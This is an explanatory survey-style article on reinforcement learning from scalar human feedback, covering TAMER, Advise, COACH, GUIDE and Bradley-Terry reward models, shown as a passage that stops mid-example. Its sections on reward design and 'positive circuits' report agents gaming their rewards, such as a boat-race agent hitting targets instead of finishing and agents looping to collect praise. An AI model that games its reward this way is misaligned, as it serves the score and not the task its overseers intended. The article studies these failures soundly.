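# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning with scalar human feedback: methods, limits and what the surveys require

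## What is human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning?

Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training software agents and robots, in which signals from people during training change what the agent learns or how it learns. The signal is usually simple, such as a thumbs up or down, a mark out of ten, or a choice between two behaviours. Engineers have trained game-playing agents, mobile robots, robot arms and language models this way. The best-known product is ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in 2022.

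In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program, rather than a person, scores the agent during training. The agent acts, the program returns a number that measures how well the action went, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score.

### A robot arm and a button

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, studied a very simple robot task in which an arm must reach a green button and press it. At any moment the arm is in some *state*, which here means the positions of its gripper and the button. It then takes an *action*, moving left, right, backward, forward or down by four or five centimetres, with some imprecision. With 700 states and five actions, there are 3,500 state-action pairs. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may be probabilistic. After each action, the agent receives a *reward*, which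 is a single number. Yu and colleagues' program gave 0.4 to 0.5 for a move towards the button, −0.4 to −0.5 for a move away, −1 for going down in the wrong place and +10 for a successful press.

Researchers model such a problem as a Markov decision process, which specifies the states, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the rewards and the starting conditions. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the arm reached that state.

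The agent tries to maximize the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, in which later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less. A reward one step ahead is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on. Suppose γ is 0.9, the gripper is two moves short of the button, and the arm moves forward twice and then down. Ignoring the imprecision, the return is 0.5 + (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.81 × 10) = 9.05.

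Two kinds of value build on the return. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The *state value* V(s) is the average of the action values in that state, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. Subtracting one from the other gives the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. For example, a half-trained arm two moves short of the button might go forward with probability 0.8 and backward with probability 0.2, and take the direct route everywhere else. Going forward has an action value of 9.05 and going backward about 6.94, so the state value is about 8.63. The advantage is therefore +0.42 for going forward and −1.69 for going backward.

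Once the arm has learned to always go forward from there, the action value of forward is still 9.05, but its advantage has dropped to zero because the arm no longer does anything else. A teacher who calls the move "good" might mean either quantity, and algorithms that learn from human scores differ in which one they assume.

### Why designers turn to people

It is easy to write a reward for pressing a button, but much less clear how to write one for a household robot or a car in city traffic, two examples from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). Success in such tasks is hard to define and measure. A signal of success only at the end also gives the agent little to learn from, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, which the agent may then collect while neglecting the task. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*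 (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) recounts a well-known case in which an agent in a boat race learned to hit targets along the track instead of heading for the finish. The survey describes reward design as a cycle in which designers write a reward, observe the resulting behavior, and revise the reward until the result is acceptable.

Even with a perfect reward function, an agent that learns by trial and error can need millions of samples to find a good policy if it uses a basic algorithm. That is tolerable in a video game, but an agent should not learn to drive by crashing into road barriers, as Knox and Stone (2009) point out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. A person who knows the task can help the agent avoid many of the bad attempts.

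One reason to ask people for judgements rather than demonstrations is that judging is easier. Knox and Stone give the example of piloting a simulated helicopter, which only an expert can do, though a layman may well be able to tell good flying from bad. Kaufmann and colleagues add that an agent that copies demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. In some tasks, the agent needs to learn the human judgement itself. Whether a worker feels safe beside a moving robot, for example, depends on the worker, and Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, see the strongest case for human feedback in settings of that kind.

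These motives lead to different designs. The person's signal has to define the goal when the reward is hard to write. If the problem is instead that exploration is slow or dangerous, the designer's original goal can stay, and the person only helps the agent reach it.

### Where a person can enter the loop

Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, divide the life of an agent into development, learning, evaluation and deployment, and they find work for people in all four. For the button-pressing arm, the openings are these:

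- An engineer defines the task by choosing the states, the actions and any reward that a program will compute.
- A teacher watches the arm and scores what it has just done.
- A teacher watches two attempts and says which was better.
- A teacher demonstrates the task, for instance by guiding the arm to the button by hand.
- A teacher advises an action for a situation, such as "go right when the gripper is left of the button".
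- A teacher intervenes in a live run, as in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), where an expert reviews the path that the agent is predicted to take, steps in on foreseeing a failure, and thereby produces preference labels for training.
- Experts on the task decide whether the arm is ready for release, needs more training or needs a different problem definition.

Retzlaff and colleagues conclude from a list like this that reinforcement learning is "fundamentally" a human-in-the-loop paradigm, even when the finished agent works alone. This is a fair reminder that somebody always chose the reward, but it is too broad as a definition because it covers every project in the field. The narrower sense, in which people supply signals while the agent is learning, distinguishes these methods from other reinforcement learning.

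What an agent learns also depends on how its algorithm uses the teacher's feedback. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi sort methods by which part of the algorithm the feedback affects. When a teacher says "bad", a method can add a negative number to the reward, or it can remove the action from the options in that state, which they count as guiding exploration. Other methods use a person's advice to change the policy directly, or combine a value function built from human input with the agent's own.

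### Three numbers called "scalar"

A scalar is a single number. Writers on human feedback use the word for three different numbers, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

A *rating* is the value a teacher picks on a scale. Yu and colleagues had 45 online workers rate the arm's moves from zero to ten and another 45 call them good or bad. They call the ratings scalar feedback and the good-or-bad verdicts binary feedback. An agent cannot sensibly maximise ratings as given, partly because the step from 5 to 7 may not mean the same to a teacher as the step from 3 to 5. The position of zero also matters. When Yu and colleagues trained agents on the raw ratings, they first subtracted five from each, because their learning algorithm performs poorly when no feedback is negative.

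The *reward* is the number the agent is trained to maximise, and it is a scalar whatever its origin, including when teachers give only thumbs or when there is no teacher at all. It can also be a mixture. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward at each step t is

r(t) = r_env(t) + λ · r_human(t)

where r_env comes from the environment, r_human is a model's prediction of the human reward, and λ sets the weight of the human part. Both the prediction and the total are scalars, but only the total is what the agent maximises.

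The *fitted score* is the output of a model trained on comparisons. A comparison is not a scalar. "Attempt A was better than attempt B" contains no statement of how good A was, or of how much better. The usual way to get a number out of such statements is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each attempt has a hidden score R and that the chance of a teacher preferring A depends on the gap:

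P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the model predicts that teachers will prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and the agent then receives those scores as its reward, even though the teachers never gave a number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the purpose of a reward model, the learned function that produces such scores, as creating a "scalar signal" for the learning algorithm. Coroiu and colleagues, writing about robotics, also say that feedback in any format must be turned into a reward score before a reinforcement learning algorithm can use it. For language models, a 2023 method called direct preference optimisation avoids this step by adjusting the policy from the comparisons themselves, without training a separate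 reward model.

The common complaint that scalar feedback is noisy is about ratings, so it does not by itself count against a chatbot trained on a scalar reward derived from comparisons.

### The overlapping names

Researchers use at least four names for this field, and Kaufmann and colleagues give the clearest account of how they relate. Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning is the broadest term. *Interactive reinforcement learning* covers algorithms that learn in interaction with people, whether the interaction sets the objective or only speeds up learning. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, is the part of interactive reinforcement learning in which human feedback defines the objective. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* is narrower still and uses mainly relative feedback, such as comparisons and rankings. RLHF can also use thumbs up or down, ratings, corrections,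 advice and remarks in ordinary language, which fall outside preference-based learning.

Under this scheme, the same thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback can fall into different categories. If the arm has no other reward and learns only from the teacher's feedback, the method is RLHF. If the arm still receives the program's reward and the feedback only helps it find the button sooner, the method is interactive reinforcement learning but not RLHF.

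Kaufmann and colleagues present this as their reading of current usage, which is inconsistent. In the 2017 paper that most authors cite as the start of modern RLHF, Paul Christiano and colleagues called their subject preference-based reinforcement learning. Kaufmann and colleagues leave learning from demonstrations out of their survey because it is not usually interactive, while Coroiu and colleagues count demonstrations among the feedback formats of RLHF for robots. The mixed reward in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* is a borderline case, because the environment defines one part of the objective and people define the other. Whether the human signal sets the goal is a better guide to a method than its label.

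### From Cobot to language models

Cobot, a program that ran in the text-based online community LambdaMOO, was one of the first agents to learn from rewards given by people. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues gave users "reward" and "punish" commands, and also counted playful verbs such as "hug" and "spank" as weaker signals. Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions of its own accord and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. It learned the preferences of users who had clear ones. Average reward, a standard measure of success in reinforcement learning, was unreliable here. It fell over the five months, but Isbell and colleagues did not consider this a failure, because people grew bored with behaviour they had once liked and satisfied users stopped giving feedback.

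Cobot's designers fed human reward into a standard algorithm as if it were any other reward. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) tested that assumption by having untrained people teach a simulated robot. Knox and Stone then dropped the assumption in their framework, TAMER, which ignores the environment's reward, learns to predict the trainer's approval, and picks the action with the highest predicted approval. COACH, an algorithm from 2017, instead treats human feedback as a sample of the advantage.

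Methods that learn from comparisons developed separately. Two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, and in 2017 Christiano and colleagues combined it with deep neural networks, training agents on Atari games from people's choices between short clips of play. Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019. OpenAI established the standard training procedure in 2022 with InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, and then used nearly the same procedure for ChatGPT.

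The terms used for the robot arm apply only partly to language models. In Lambert's account, the state becomes a prompt and the action becomes a complete response, which receives a single reward. In the standard version, the response does not determine the next prompt, so there is no sequence of states to plan through, and implementations usually set γ to 1. The policy starts from a model already trained on a vast body of text.

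RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model. Lambert places it between fine-tuning on example answers and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program rather than a person can check the answer. Work with robots has stayed small by comparison. Coroiu and colleagues searched for studies from 2020 to 2025 in which real people trained a robot with feedback and the researchers measured effects on both the robot and the people. They found 20, ten of which had fewer than 25 participants.

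## When a person scores an action, what does the score tell the agent?

The simplest approach is to treat the score as the reward. A teacher presses a key, the program turns the press into +1 or −1, and the agent maximises the sum of those numbers. Cobot's designers did this, and it is attractive because every standard algorithm then runs without changes. But it only works if the teacher's scores concern what has just happened, keep the same meaning throughout training, and add up to the highest total for the behaviour the teacher wants. Experiments with real teachers cast doubt on all three conditions.

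### Sophie's kitchen

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions in each. At any moment a teacher could drag the mouse to send a reward between −1 and +1, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The instructions described these rewards as feedback and said that teachers could not tell Sophie what to do.

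Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method that revises the estimated value of an action each time the agent takes it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is the learning rate. Thomaz and colleagues set α to 0.3 and the discount factor γ to 0.75. The clicks on objects served only to show what people meant. The algorithm ignored them and treated every reward as feedback on the latest action.

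Seventeen of the 18 people succeeded, so the naive reading has some use. But they also sent messages that the algorithm couldn't interpret. Fifteen of them rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray while it sat on the shelf in front of Sophie. Sophie had done nothing to earn that reward, and the teachers evidently meant "use this next". Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the last object Sophie had used. Q-learning credits such a reward to the previous action, which may have had nothing to do with the rewarded object.

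People also praised more than they blamed. On average, 69.8 per cent of a teacher's rewards were positive, and most teachers gave mainly positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was acting correctly. Some said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues suggest another possible cause. A Q-learning agent does not visibly react to a negative reward, so people may have concluded that it was ignoring them. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) examines how this bias relates to a robot's appearance.

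The teachers also changed their habits during training. Cobot's users got bored and stopped giving feedback, but Sophie's teachers gave feedback increasingly often over the first three quarters of training, averaging 0.77 rewards per action over the whole session. They noticed that Sophie improved in jumps after a restart, concluded that their feedback was working, and gave more. Many tried clicking on objects but stopped when they saw no effect. A benevolent teacher should adapt like this, but Q-learning gains more from early rewards and treats the source of reward as fixed.

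### Loops that pay

The surplus of praise does the most damage when an agent adds up scores over a long future. Suppose a robot can circle through four positions near its goal, and the teacher scores the four moves +1, +1, +1 and −1 because three look like progress and one goes backwards. Each lap earns +2. From the position where the lap starts, a single move would reach the goal, end the attempt and earn +5. After three laps the robot has +6, which is already more than it would have earned by going straight to the goal. If it does not discount later rewards, the highest-scoring policy is to circle for ever, and no finite bonus for finishing will change that.

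Only heavy discounting changes the comparison. Endless circling is worth about 51 at γ = 0.99 and 5.8 at γ = 0.9, both more than the +5, so the robot keeps circling. At γ = 0.75 circling is worth about 2.8, so the robot finishes.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the "positive circuits" problem. They first reviewed data from 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to solve Mountain Car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills until it can climb out. Forty-five had given more positive reward than negative in total, and one had given equal amounts. Even the eight people whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game had given more positive reward than negative.

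Knox and Stone then fitted a model to each of the 19 Mountain Car trainers' scores and trained new agents to maximise the modelled scores under different discount factors. At γ = 1, the agents performed as badly as possible with all 19 models, and at γ = 0.99, they did so with 18. For every trainer, the agent that failed at γ = 1 collected more predicted human reward than the agent trained with γ = 0, so maximising the modelled scores led the agents to do the opposite of what the trainers wanted.

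These trainers had taught agents that maximized only the next score, and might have scored differently had they seen an agent going in circles. So Knox and Stone ran a live version in which online workers taught an agent to cross a grid of 30 cells under one of five discount factors (γ). Success again fell as γ rose. Of the 42 trainers, 35 produced a reward model with at least one loop whose total reward was positive. The workers tried to adapt. When γ was 0.99 or 1, most gave more punishment than praise, and a trainer at γ = 0.9 remarked that the robot responded only to the punishment key. Even so, half of the trainers who mostly punished had created a loop with a positive total.

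The theory of reward shaping, the practice of adding extra reward to speed up learning, explains what goes wrong. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the classical condition that extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a fixed number to each state. With γ = 1, this extra reward sums to zero over any round trip. Human praise does not have this form, because a teacher who says "good" for three steps towards the goal rarely says "bad" with equal force for the steps that undo them.

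Designers can avoid this problem in two ways. The first is to discount future reward heavily, which they had already been doing without remarking on it. Knox and Stone report that Cobot used γ = 0.7 and Sophie 0.75, whereas researchers with programmed rewards rarely go below 0.9. But an agent that discounts heavily looks only a few steps ahead, so the teacher has to steer each step. The second is to make the task continuous. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start and keeps receiving reward, so finishing no longer cuts it off from future praise. In the grid, this removed the problem at γ = 0.99. Agents at that value also coped better when Knox and Stone blocked the route they had learned: 9 of the 19 successful agents found another way to the goal, compared with only one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. The agents at γ = 0.99 had apparently learned where the goal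 was, as well as which moves the teacher liked.

That success depended on recalculating the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a large task. Most reinforcement learning algorithms update mainly the states near the agent. When Knox and Stone switched to such an algorithm, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. They suspect that praise was again the cause, because it makes familiar states look better than ones the agent has never seen.

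### TAMER: the score as a label

TAMER discounts future scores completely by setting γ to 0. Knox and Stone (2009) argue that an attentive person considers where a move will lead before scoring it. By contrast, when a programmed reward arrives only at the end of a task, the agent has to work out which of its earlier actions earned it. On their account, a human score already reflects that person's judgment of the move's long-run merit, so adding up future scores would count the future twice.

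Learning then becomes ordinary prediction. The agent keeps a model Ĥ(s, a) of the score the teacher would give to action a in state s. In the simplest version Ĥ is a weighted sum of features f(s, a), which are numbers describing the situation and the move. When a score h arrives, the agent adjusts the weights w in proportion to its error:

w ← w + α [h − Ĥ(s, a)] f(s, a)

The agent takes the action with the highest predicted score. If the teacher gives no score, the agent leaves its predictions unchanged, because silence may mean that the teacher is distracted or has finished. The predictions only have to rank the actions in each state correctly, not match the size of the teacher's scores. The agent usually doesn't need to try random actions, because a teacher who keeps punishing a bad action pushes its predicted score below that of some alternative, which the agent tries next. This fails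 if there is a good action that the teacher doesn't know about.

TAMER agents learned quickly from human trainers. Nine trainers got their Tetris agents to an average of 65.89 lines by the third game, while a standard algorithm that Knox and Stone tuned themselves cleared about 30 after hundreds of games. Methods that search directly for a good policy reached hundreds of thousands of lines, but needed thousands of games. The trainers sped up early learning, but most of them stopped by the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further.

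### Advise: the score as evidence

A teacher who says "right" may not be measuring anything. In Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), the label is evidence about which action is best, and the agent weighs it as it would any unreliable witness. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that the teacher knows the best action but that each label comes through correctly only with probability C. Let d be the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the action is optimal:

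P = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

If a teacher's labels are correct with probability C = 0.8, one "right" label gives a 0.8 probability that the action is optimal, and a surplus of three "right" labels over "wrong" ones gives about 0.98. Equal numbers of each give 0.5, as does any number of labels from a teacher with C = 0.5, who labels at random. If only one action can be optimal, a "right" label for one action lowers the probability of the others. The probability that action a is optimal is then proportional to C^d(a) × (1 − C)^D, where d(a) is the number of "right" labels for a minus the number of "wrong" ones, and D is the sum of d over all the other actions.

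An agent using Advise still learns from the environment's reward in the usual way. From this it estimates how likely each action is to be optimal, then multiplies these probabilities by the ones from the person's labels. If its own experience gives 0.6 to left and 0.4 to forward, and the labels give 0.2 and 0.8, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, which become 0.27 and 0.73 when rescaled to add up to one. The more certain source has more influence on the result.

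Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. On a scale where 0 is an agent without a teacher and 1 is the maximum, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger when every action received a correct label. Converting the same labels into reward gave scores of 0.54 and 0.11. When the teacher was right only 55 per cent of the time, Advise performed close to or better than the unaided agent, whereas converting labels into reward could make the agent perform worse than it did without a teacher. In Pac-Man, when half the actions were labelled with 80 per cent accuracy, a method that biased the choice of action did better than Advise. Advise also had the advantage of being given the true value of C, which a designer would not know for a real person.

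The original method counts labels separately for each state, which doesn't work when states are camera images, because the same image never occurs twice. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replace the counts with a neural network that generalizes labels to similar states. They model whether an action is truly optimal as a hidden variable, and the person's label as noisy evidence of it. Their tests were also simulations.

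### COACH: the score as an advantage

TAMER and Advise both assume that an action in a given state deserves the same score however the agent has been behaving. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Online workers had to train the dog to reach a yellow cell quickly without crossing green ones. They learned beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog made a needlessly long detour around it, and a good dog took the shortest clean route. After every step, the worker moved a slider between −50, marked with punishments such as a mild electric shock, and +50, marked with praise and treats.

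The dog followed a script. It behaved as described for two rounds, and in the third every dog took the detour. All the workers therefore saw the same action in the same place at the first step of the third round, and only the dog's history differed. Workers with a bad dog scored that step +9.8 on average, those with an alright dog −18.3, and those with a good dog −10.8. Because the sign changed with the dog's history, the scores cannot reflect only a fixed opinion of the action.

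This is strong evidence against fixed scores, though it comes from one step of one task, and the workers had been told explicitly how good the dog was. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people's feedback is well modeled by the advantage, which measures an action against the policy's own average. This explains why the bad dog was praised, since the detour was an improvement for that dog. It fits the other two groups less well. When an alright dog takes its usual detour, it is following its policy, so the advantage is zero, yet it got the harshest scores. A good dog that returns to the detour should have scored lower than the alright dog, but the two groups did not differ significantly. The workers were probably comparing the dog with both its own past behavior and the correct route.

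If scores are advantages, they can go straight into the policy. MacGlashan and colleagues built their algorithm, COACH, on a family of methods with two learned parts. One is the policy, and the other, the critic, estimates after each action how much better or worse things went than expected. COACH puts the person in the critic's place. When the agent takes action a in state s and receives the score f, it changes the parameters θ of its policy π by

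θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a | s)

The last term is a gradient, the direction of change that most increases the probability of the action just taken. A positive score moves the policy in that direction and a negative score moves it the opposite way, with larger scores moving it further. If the scores equal the advantage on average, the policy reaches a local optimum. The proof still holds if the teacher adds to the scores any amount that depends on the state but not on the action.

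This reading makes sense of several things good animal trainers do. Praise can tail off once a habit is secure, because the action's advantage is by then zero. A trainer can reward a clumsy first attempt and later punish the same move. The size of the score can also show how much a mistake matters. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach five behaviours to a real wheeled robot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds based on noisy camera features.

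### One set of scores, three policies

The three algorithms respond differently to the same scores. Suppose that in some state an arm can go left, which leads to the button by a detour, or forward, which leads there directly. It goes left three times and gets +1 each time, goes forward and gets +1, then goes left again and gets −1. In the table, TAMER starts from predictions of zero with a learning rate of 0.5, Advise uses C = 0.8 and assumes exactly one best action, and COACH starts from even odds with a single parameter and a learning rate of 1. The probability for Advise comes from the labels alone.

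| Move and score | TAMER: predicted score for left, forward | Advise: probability that left is best | COACH: probability of choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, +1 | 0.50, 0 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Left, +1 | 0.75, 0 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Left, +1 | 0.88, 0 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Forward, +1 | 0.88, 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Left, −1 | −0.06, 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

TAMER now goes forward every time. Advise still favours left by four to one. COACH chooses between them almost at random. (The moves are the same for all three only to allow the comparison. A greedy TAMER agent would not have tried forward at the fourth step, with left at 0.88 and forward at zero.)

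Whether Advise or TAMER is right depends on what the teacher meant by the last −1. If it was a mistake, Advise is right, and TAMER has let one bad label outweigh three good ones. If the teacher praised left only as an improvement on something worse and now wants the direct route, Advise still favors left because of praise that no longer applies. The teacher would have to praise forward or punish left twice more before Advise favored forward. TAMER reaches the direct route sooner, but only because its large learning rate gives recent scores so much weight.

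TAMER can unlearn a good action when the teacher's praise fades. Suppose the arm has mastered the forward move and the teacher reasonably responds with +1, then +0.5, then +0.1. TAMER's prediction for forward sinks towards 0.1. If some rarely tried action still has a prediction of 0.3 from early in training, the arm switches to it and unlearns the forward move. MacGlashan and colleagues report an example of this on their robot. Complete silence would have been safe, because TAMER ignores it. Fading praise does not hurt Advise, which counts a faint plus the same as a strong one, but this also means Advise cannot distinguish a serious mistake from a trivial one.

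COACH's updates go wrong when the teacher uses fixed labels. If a person gives +1 to every acceptable move, however often the arm has made it, the average push between those moves is zero, but each score still reinforces the move just made, so the policy drifts towards whichever acceptable moves the arm happened to try first. If better moves get higher scores, the error averages out, because adding the same amount to every action's score does not change the average direction of the update. However, this averaging takes many scores, and people tire of giving them.

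None of the three can use the messages that Sophie's teachers sent about the bowl. All three assign praise for a future action to the previous action.

The simulated studies cannot show which reading of the score is most accurate. In Griffith and colleagues' study, the simulated teacher used a hand-made list of the best action in each state, so it gave exactly the kind of labels that Advise assumes. A simulated teacher that marks the same action the same way throughout training will always favour algorithms built on that assumption. Only experiments with people can help answer the question. The clearest of these, the dog experiment, is evidence against reading scores as fixed labels, but it does not fully support reading them as advantages.

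### Which action did the teacher mean?

All of this assumes that the agent can match each score to the right action. In Tetris it usually can, because a piece lands less than once a second. In Mountain Car, the agent took a new action about every 150 milliseconds, so it had already taken another one by the time a trainer pressed the key.

Knox and Stone account for the teacher's delay by dividing each score among recent actions. They choose a probability distribution for the delay between an event and the teacher's response. Each action's share of the credit is the probability that the teacher was responding to something that happened during that action. For Mountain Car, they assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. Each action lasts 150 milliseconds, and the last one before the key press gets no credit because nobody reacts that fast. The one before it gets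 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each. TAMER then compares the score with its prediction for this weighted mixture of actions and adjusts its model's weights to reduce the error.

COACH shifts the score back by a fixed number of steps, d, and also lets it affect earlier actions. The agent keeps a running trace of the gradients of its past actions. At each step it multiplies the trace by a factor λ and adds the gradient of the action from d steps ago. A score then updates the policy along the whole trace. MacGlashan and colleagues take delays of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds as typical, and in that time a robot that decides every 33 milliseconds makes between 6 and 24 decisions. Griffith and colleagues left the problem of delay to future work.

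Deep TAMER, a 2018 version of TAMER, replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network so the agent can learn from images. For each score, it collects the recent state-action pairs that the teacher might have been scoring and trains the network to reduce the squared error Σ (Ĥ(s, a) − f)² over them. It also stores these examples and trains on them repeatedly, because a single pass over a person's feedback provides far too little data for a network.

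In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) tested how delayed feedback affects an agent that ignores the delay. A simulated observer scored the agent's moves in a maze, giving +1 for a move that reduced the distance to the goal and −1 otherwise. When the feedback was immediate, adding it to the environment's reward worked better than using that reward alone. When 60 per cent of the signals came one step late and 10 per cent two steps late, the gain disappeared. In a maze, a delay of one step can cause the agent to apply the −1 for a wrong move to the next move, which corrected it.

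Their own algorithm, DQN-TAMER, keeps two separate estimates. Q predicts the long-run reward from the environment, H predicts the person's feedback, and the agent picks the action with the highest value of

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a)

The weight α_h shrinks at every step, so the person has the most influence at the start and eventually none. This matters because people stop giving feedback. When feedback stopped after 30 rounds, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the environment. DQN-TAMER also coped with being wrong about feedback delay, which it assumed was equally likely to be zero, one or two steps. In a demonstration with a small robot car, software read the teacher's face through a camera and scored a happy expression as +1 and unhappy ones as −1. It got the sign wrong about 15 per cent of the time, but the car still learned its maze.

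It is unclear how carefully a designer must model the delay. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026), which adds human feedback to agents that learn from recorded demonstrations, compares windows of 300, 600 and 1,000 milliseconds for spreading credit on a navigation task. The success rates were 0.69, 0.71 and 0.76, with standard deviations above 0.4, so the differences may be due to chance, but performance did not collapse at any setting. An agent that learns from recordings can also tolerate more imprecision than one that must act while the teacher is still reacting.

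### Continuous scores in real time

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) returns to the naive answer, treating the score as reward. It asks the teacher to hover a mouse over a scale while the agent runs, so that every step gets a score and the teacher can give intermediate scores. The program shifts the scores back in time by a constant delay and adds each one to the environment's reward. The agent then maximises the total with γ = 0.99, the setting at which 18 of the 19 Mountain Car models had failed.

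Fifty people without special training each guided agents in a bowling game, a search for treasure in a maze and a game of hide-and-seek. Each person scored the agent for ten minutes, and then a neural network that had been learning to predict those scores took over for another ten. The methods performed about equally well in bowling. In the other two games, agents trained this way had success rates up to 30 percentage points higher than agents trained with the same algorithm without human feedback.

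Positive circuits did not ruin these agents, and the design of the tasks may explain this. In both maze games, the environment gave −1 for every step and +10 for success. If the mouse scale runs from −1 to +1, even a teacher who praises every action cannot give a loop a positive total, because the step penalty cancels the praise. Each attempt at the treasure search also ended after at most 15 seconds. Treating the human score as ordinary reward seems tolerable when the environment has its own reward that penalises delay, but it would be riskier in a task where the human score is the only reward.

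Zhang and colleagues' GUIDE agents also beat a strengthened version of Deep TAMER, by up to 40 percentage points in the maze games across all 50 teachers. The comparison shows that GUIDE as a whole works better, but not how much of the gain comes from treating scores as reward. Deep TAMER learns only from the person, while the GUIDE agents also had the environment's reward, and the two groups of teachers used different interfaces.

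After trying the system on themselves, the researchers set a constant delay for all trainers of two seconds for bowling and one second for the other two games. Both delays are longer than the 0.2 to 0.8 seconds in the COACH study, perhaps because judging a whole scene takes longer than reacting to a single event. In hide-and-seek, the fastest of the three games, people with quicker reflexes trained better agents. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a closer match between these people's scores and the moves they meant to score.

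Shifting scores by a constant amount of time can correct for a teacher's reaction delay but not for changes in the teacher's criteria, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge often evolve during training. The network that stands in for the teacher has to fit one function to scores from different stages of a session, even though a 0.5 in the second minute may mean something different from a 0.5 in the ninth. To address this, *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) compares scores within a short time window and keeps only which of two moments the teacher rated higher, on the assumption that the teacher's standard has not changed much in between. The agent's reward model then learns from those comparisons.

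## How are comparisons turned into a reward?

Pref-GUIDE collects scores and then reduces them to comparisons, but it is more common to collect comparisons directly. A person watches two short stretches of behaviour, usually called clips or segments, and picks the better one. The algorithm then has to produce a numerical reward for every step the agent takes, including the great majority that nobody has judged.

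### The loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the procedure that most later work follows. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the total reward that a reward model predicts.
2. A program takes pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person. The person picks one, calls them equally good, or answers that they cannot be compared.
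3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model, a neural network, to fit all the answers so far.

The agent keeps training without waiting for the person's answers. Those answers update the reward model, which changes the agent's behaviour, and the new behaviour supplies new clips to compare. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program discards pairs that the person could not compare.

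The network gives a number to each observation and action, and a clip's score R is the sum of these numbers over its steps. As before, the Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between two clips' scores into the probability that a person prefers one of them. Fitting the scores means minimising the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices:

loss = − Σ log P(chosen clip preferred to rejected clip)

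The loss is a sum over all the comparisons. If the model gave the human's choice a probability P of 0.99, that choice adds 0.01 to the loss. A choice with a P of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with a P of 0.1 adds 2.3. During training, each choice pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down in proportion to 1 − P, so the choices with the lowest P have the most effect.

### Three attempts and a few votes

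Suppose the button-pressing arm makes three attempts, A, B and C. Three people compare A with B, and two of them choose A. Three compare B with C, and two choose B. Nobody compares A with C.

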